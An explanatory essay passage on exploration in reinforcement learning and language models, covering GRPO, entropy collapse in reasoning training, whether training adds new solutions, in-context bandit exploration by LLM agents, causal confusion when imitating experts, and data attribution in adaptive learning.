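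*Predictable Exploration* finds two difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to explore in a way that others can predict. If the agent can also predict its own exploration, it can't form reliable estimates for the actions it knows it won't take. Others may also take advantage of a predictable action. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, someone who predictably cooperates invites betrayal.

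The essay therefore suggests trying out policies instead of single actions. One such policy is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the other player does, which rewards that player for cooperating. An earlier stage of the agent's reasoning would choose the policy and a later, better-informed stage would carry it out, so that the choice is uncertain for the agent but predictable for others. The essay does not resolve how early the first stage should be. It also notes that a shrewd opponent could teach the agent a policy that suits the opponent by rewarding and punishing selectively.

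A central bank could apply the same idea by drawing one of several rules at random, announcing it and following it for five years. Unlike a quarterly surprise, this would show how the economy behaves when people know the rule. But it would provide only ten draws in fifty years, and towards the end of each term people would start responding to the rule they expected next. If they also expected the bank to adopt whichever rule had done best, Chemla and Hennessy's objection would apply too.

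## Exploration when language models are trained and used as agents

Developers who train language models can collect thousands of randomly sampled answers in a single step. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and draws one at random, so the same problem gets different answers on different attempts. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew eight answers to each of 512 maths or coding problems at a time. A program checked the answers, and training then raised the probability of those that scored above the average for the same problem.

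When a language model is trained on scored answers, the problem is the state, the answer is the action and the model is the policy. No hidden cause can affect both the answer and its score, because the answer depends only on the problem, the model and chance. The propensity of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which the software already calculates.

### Why sampling gives a valid estimate

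Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and let r(y) be the score, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The aim of training is to raise the average score, J. The gradient of J, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises J fastest, is

∇J = E[r(y) × ∇log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over answers drawn from the model. This follows from writing J as the sum of π(y | x) × r(y) over all possible answers. A small change in π equals π times the change in log π, so each answer enters the gradient with weight π(y | x), and drawing answers from the model gives them exactly those weights. The sample average is therefore right on average, and nobody needs a theory of what makes an answer correct. If the software always kept the likeliest answer instead, the weights would be wrong.

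A common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the score with an advantage:

A = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Subtracting the average score removes much of the noise. With right-or-wrong scores, it doesn't change the expected direction of the update for each problem, and dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each problem counts.

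A valid estimate can still be a weak one. Suppose the model has two methods for solving a problem and picks the better one with probability p. The gradient for the log-odds of that choice is

p(1 − p) × (difference in success rates).

The first factor is the variance of the choice, which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The push towards the better method is therefore about 25 times weaker when the model tries that method only 1% of the time than when it tries it half the time.

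### When all eight answers score alike

If every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight answers and a success rate of p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance that all eight score alike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 99.2% |

Little is lost when the model already solves a problem 99% of the time. But at a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 125 groups on average to get one with both correct and incorrect answers to compare. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes training as stagnating when the model can't produce a single correct answer in a group.

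Scores can also keep varying after the model has stopped trying different methods. Researchers therefore track entropy, the average of −log π over the tokens the model draws. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of an agent that searches for information fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.6% to 1.3%.

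Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. The relation between performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted separately for each model and type of task. At zero entropy this gives a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

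The formula predicts well, but it doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. Both quantities change quickly early in training and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues also note that other models, and training on answers from other sources, have shown different patterns.

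They attribute the fall in entropy to the model's existing probabilities. Reinforcing a token that was already likely concentrates the probabilities, while reinforcing a rare one spreads them out. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so most successful tokens were already likely. Training therefore lowers entropy on most steps, which makes rare successes even less frequent.

### Keeping some variation

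Cui and colleagues found that simple ways of rewarding entropy directly were ineffective, so they instead limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method skips the update for a few randomly chosen tokens among those that were both likely and successful. Their KL-Cov method penalises large changes to the most extreme of these tokens. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's gain was about 15 points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. These comparisons change the training itself, so they are better evidence than the fitted curve that lost variation limits performance.

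*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a limited bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens. It found that these tokens, such as "because" and "however", often mark turns in the reasoning. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that such bonuses often fail to prevent entropy collapse because they also strengthen learning on those tokens, which can raise or lower entropy.

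A third remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the limit on how much training can increase a token's probability in one round, so that rare tokens can grow faster. With a limit of 20%, a successful token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops pushing it, while one at 90% has room to reach 100%. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall, and warns that entropy can instead grow until noise overwhelms the learning signal.

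Entropy measures how unpredictable the tokens are, which is a poor guide to how many different ideas the model tries, because a model can keep varying its wording while using one method. If each token in a 1,000-token solution had a 1% chance of being replaced at random, only about one solution in 23,000 would be unchanged. In the same way, random steps kept the diver from reaching the chest.

### New solutions or better odds on old ones

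Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training lets a model find solutions that the original "base" model could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

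Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models across maths, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. A base model could get many answers right by luck with so many attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that training makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, instead of adding new ones.

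Newer evidence mostly supports this for released models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts:

- **Finishing** is answering before the limit on length runs out.
- **Reliability** is being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

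Under tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens, the main gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

There is also evidence that training can produce new behaviour. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which long training, or controlled tasks that combine simple skills, produced behaviour that extensive sampling from the base model did not. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows, if the reward is correct and gives enough credit for partial progress.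 For example, if a task requires pressing 20 correct buttons in a row, a learner told after each press whether it was right would need about 11 attempts instead of about a million.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so "the base model can't do it" means only that it didn't in some number of attempts. Eight attempts are too few to rule out a solution with a 1% chance, and even 1,000 would almost certainly miss one with a chance of one in a million. Training that rewards only final answers is also very unlikely to find that second solution, because the model would so rarely produce it.

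Even when training mainly improves the odds of a correct answer, the loss of variety may be avoidable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version together on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice when the two disagreed about the most likely next token, and otherwise drew the token from the base model. About 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but they recovered 90.5% of its gain in accuracy.

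| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model used an average of 3.2 different openings across 16 answers to a problem, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. The hybrid also runs two models for every token, so the comparison favours it if computing time matters. The result still shows that it is possible to keep most of the accuracy while avoiding most of the loss of variety.

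Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", one of the trained model's simpler choices, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut accuracy from 10% to about 4.5%.

### Language models that choose what to try

People also use trained language models as agents that choose actions, receive the results and choose again. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can learn only from the record of actions and results in its prompt. Drawing tokens at random doesn't ensure exploration, because the model may put nearly all the probability on one action.

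In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on, much like a greedy algorithm. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, choosing all the buttons about equally often until the end.

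The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's average result instead of the raw record. It earned rewards similar to those of Thompson sampling. But somebody has to write the summary, which is easy for five buttons and hard when an agent faces a new situation each time.

Later models have some of the same weaknesses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored too little when choosing between two options. It reports that raising the temperature, which makes token draws more random, changed how the choices looked but not the underlying strategy. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly delegated work to one of two other agents. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds each, they usually settled on one agent within the first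 few rounds, often the worse one.

A model might explore too little because it prefers immediate reward. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) removed that motive by using a game in which pressing buttons earns nothing. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and must then name the biased button. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time, while people and the best models both succeeded about 61% of the time.

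Guiomar and colleagues then separated losses caused by poor button choices from losses caused by misreading the results. Longer reasoning reduced losses from misreading by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices by only 3.0. Several models interpreted evidence as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to collect.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested how five leading models, including GPT-5.4, choose experiments. The experiments came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as proteins and catalysts, so the researchers could look up each result. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no configuration reliably beat it overall. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet chose experiments close to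 those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the record of past experiments, the models explored again.

That fits with the success of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' summary, since in both cases the models explored better without a raw list of past results. But an agent still needs some record of those results, because it also shows which experiments worked. Akke and colleagues gave some models a tool that reported how uncertain each prediction was, which only partly solved the problem.

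Training a model to complete tasks can make it worse at exploring. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored simulated environments without a task. Training the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO to complete tasks cut the share of checkpoints it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. This resembles the loss of entropy in maths training, since the model is rewarded for finishing the current task but not for finding information that would help with a later one.

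A designer can have the model estimate the value of each action and let ordinary software make the random choice. The system then does not rely on the model to explore, and the propensity of each choice is known and can be logged. If the model instead makes the choice itself after reasoning at length, the propensity is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that choice, which nobody can calculate exactly.

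### Mistaking an action for evidence

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model trained on records of people's actions can make mistakes when it acts for itself, even if it predicts those people's actions perfectly.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, but the records include only which box the expert opened and what was inside. A model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model now picks a box by imitating the expert, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the chance of finding one is 50%. The prediction is wrong because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where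 the prize is.

The location is a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about what came before it:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

The error can prevent learning over repeated choices. Suppose the good box pays out on 60% of days and the other on 40%, and the expert picks the good one on 90% of days. A model that treats its own choice of box 1 as the expert's multiplies the odds that box 1 is good by 9. A day without a payout should multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The odds then rise sixfold each time the model picks box 1 and gets no payout, so it becomes more certain that box 1 is good even if the box never pays. If the model didn't count its own choices as evidence, five failures in a row would reduce even odds to about 0.13.

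This could produce the early commitment seen in bandit tests, but those tests do not isolate it as the cause. With the remedy, imitating the expert becomes Thompson sampling, because the model in effect draws a location from its current beliefs and opens that box.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested another remedy, retraining the model on its own attempts. Their small model learned from experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five varied and were known only to the experts. The model learned to predict success even after its own guesses. After retraining on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, a measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate stayed at about 17%, because retraining improved its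 predictions of success without revealing the five varying settings.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about future actions. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even if it would always follow a first diamond with two more. Retraining the model on its own successful games eventually removes this error. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers has a similar effect, since the model learns from the consequences of its own actions instead of an expert's.

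### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A model trained on records can still learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert in a world with five variables. The expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen target. Variable D never affected variable E in training but did in the test, so the agent had to discover this by experimenting. It still earned close to the best possible reward. In a larger version of the task, the agent also learned to experiment only on variables marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen the expert test.

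This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because Lampinen and colleagues' expert based its choices only on results that the agent could also see. The agent could therefore copy the expert's procedure safely. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging may be similarly useful if they record why people tried each step. A record of an experienced doctor's decisions is riskier to imitate if the doctor saw things that weren't in the chart.

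Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples that covered only two of these features, it could discover that the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The worlds in all these tests were small and allowed few experiments, so the results don't show that a model could plan research in a laboratory.

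### Tracing the effect of one observation

Developers often want to know how much a piece of data influenced a trained model. With a fixed dataset, they can ask how the model would differ without that piece. Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this question has two meanings when the learner's choices determine its later data.

The greedy app abandoned message A after one failure. One method, which Rege calls replay, removes the influence of that failure but keeps all the later records. Those records contain only B, so nothing replaces the missing result in the app's estimate of A. The other method lets the app continue from that day and collect new data, so it might try A again and find that it works. Rege proves that replay can't, in general, reveal the effect under the second method, and gives a bandit example in which the two effects have opposite signs.

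Logged data can identify the second effect if the learner influences later data only through actions with known probabilities, and if overlap holds. They cannot identify it if the learner also changes, in unknown ways, which situations arise or how rewards follow from actions. Training on a fixed set of maths problems meets the first condition, because the problems and the checking program stay the same while the model changes. Overlap is harder to maintain, because a model that has lost most of its variation almost never produces the answers that a differently trained version would have given. A system that learns from conversations with its users can fail the first condition as well, because what people ask next depends on what the model has told them.
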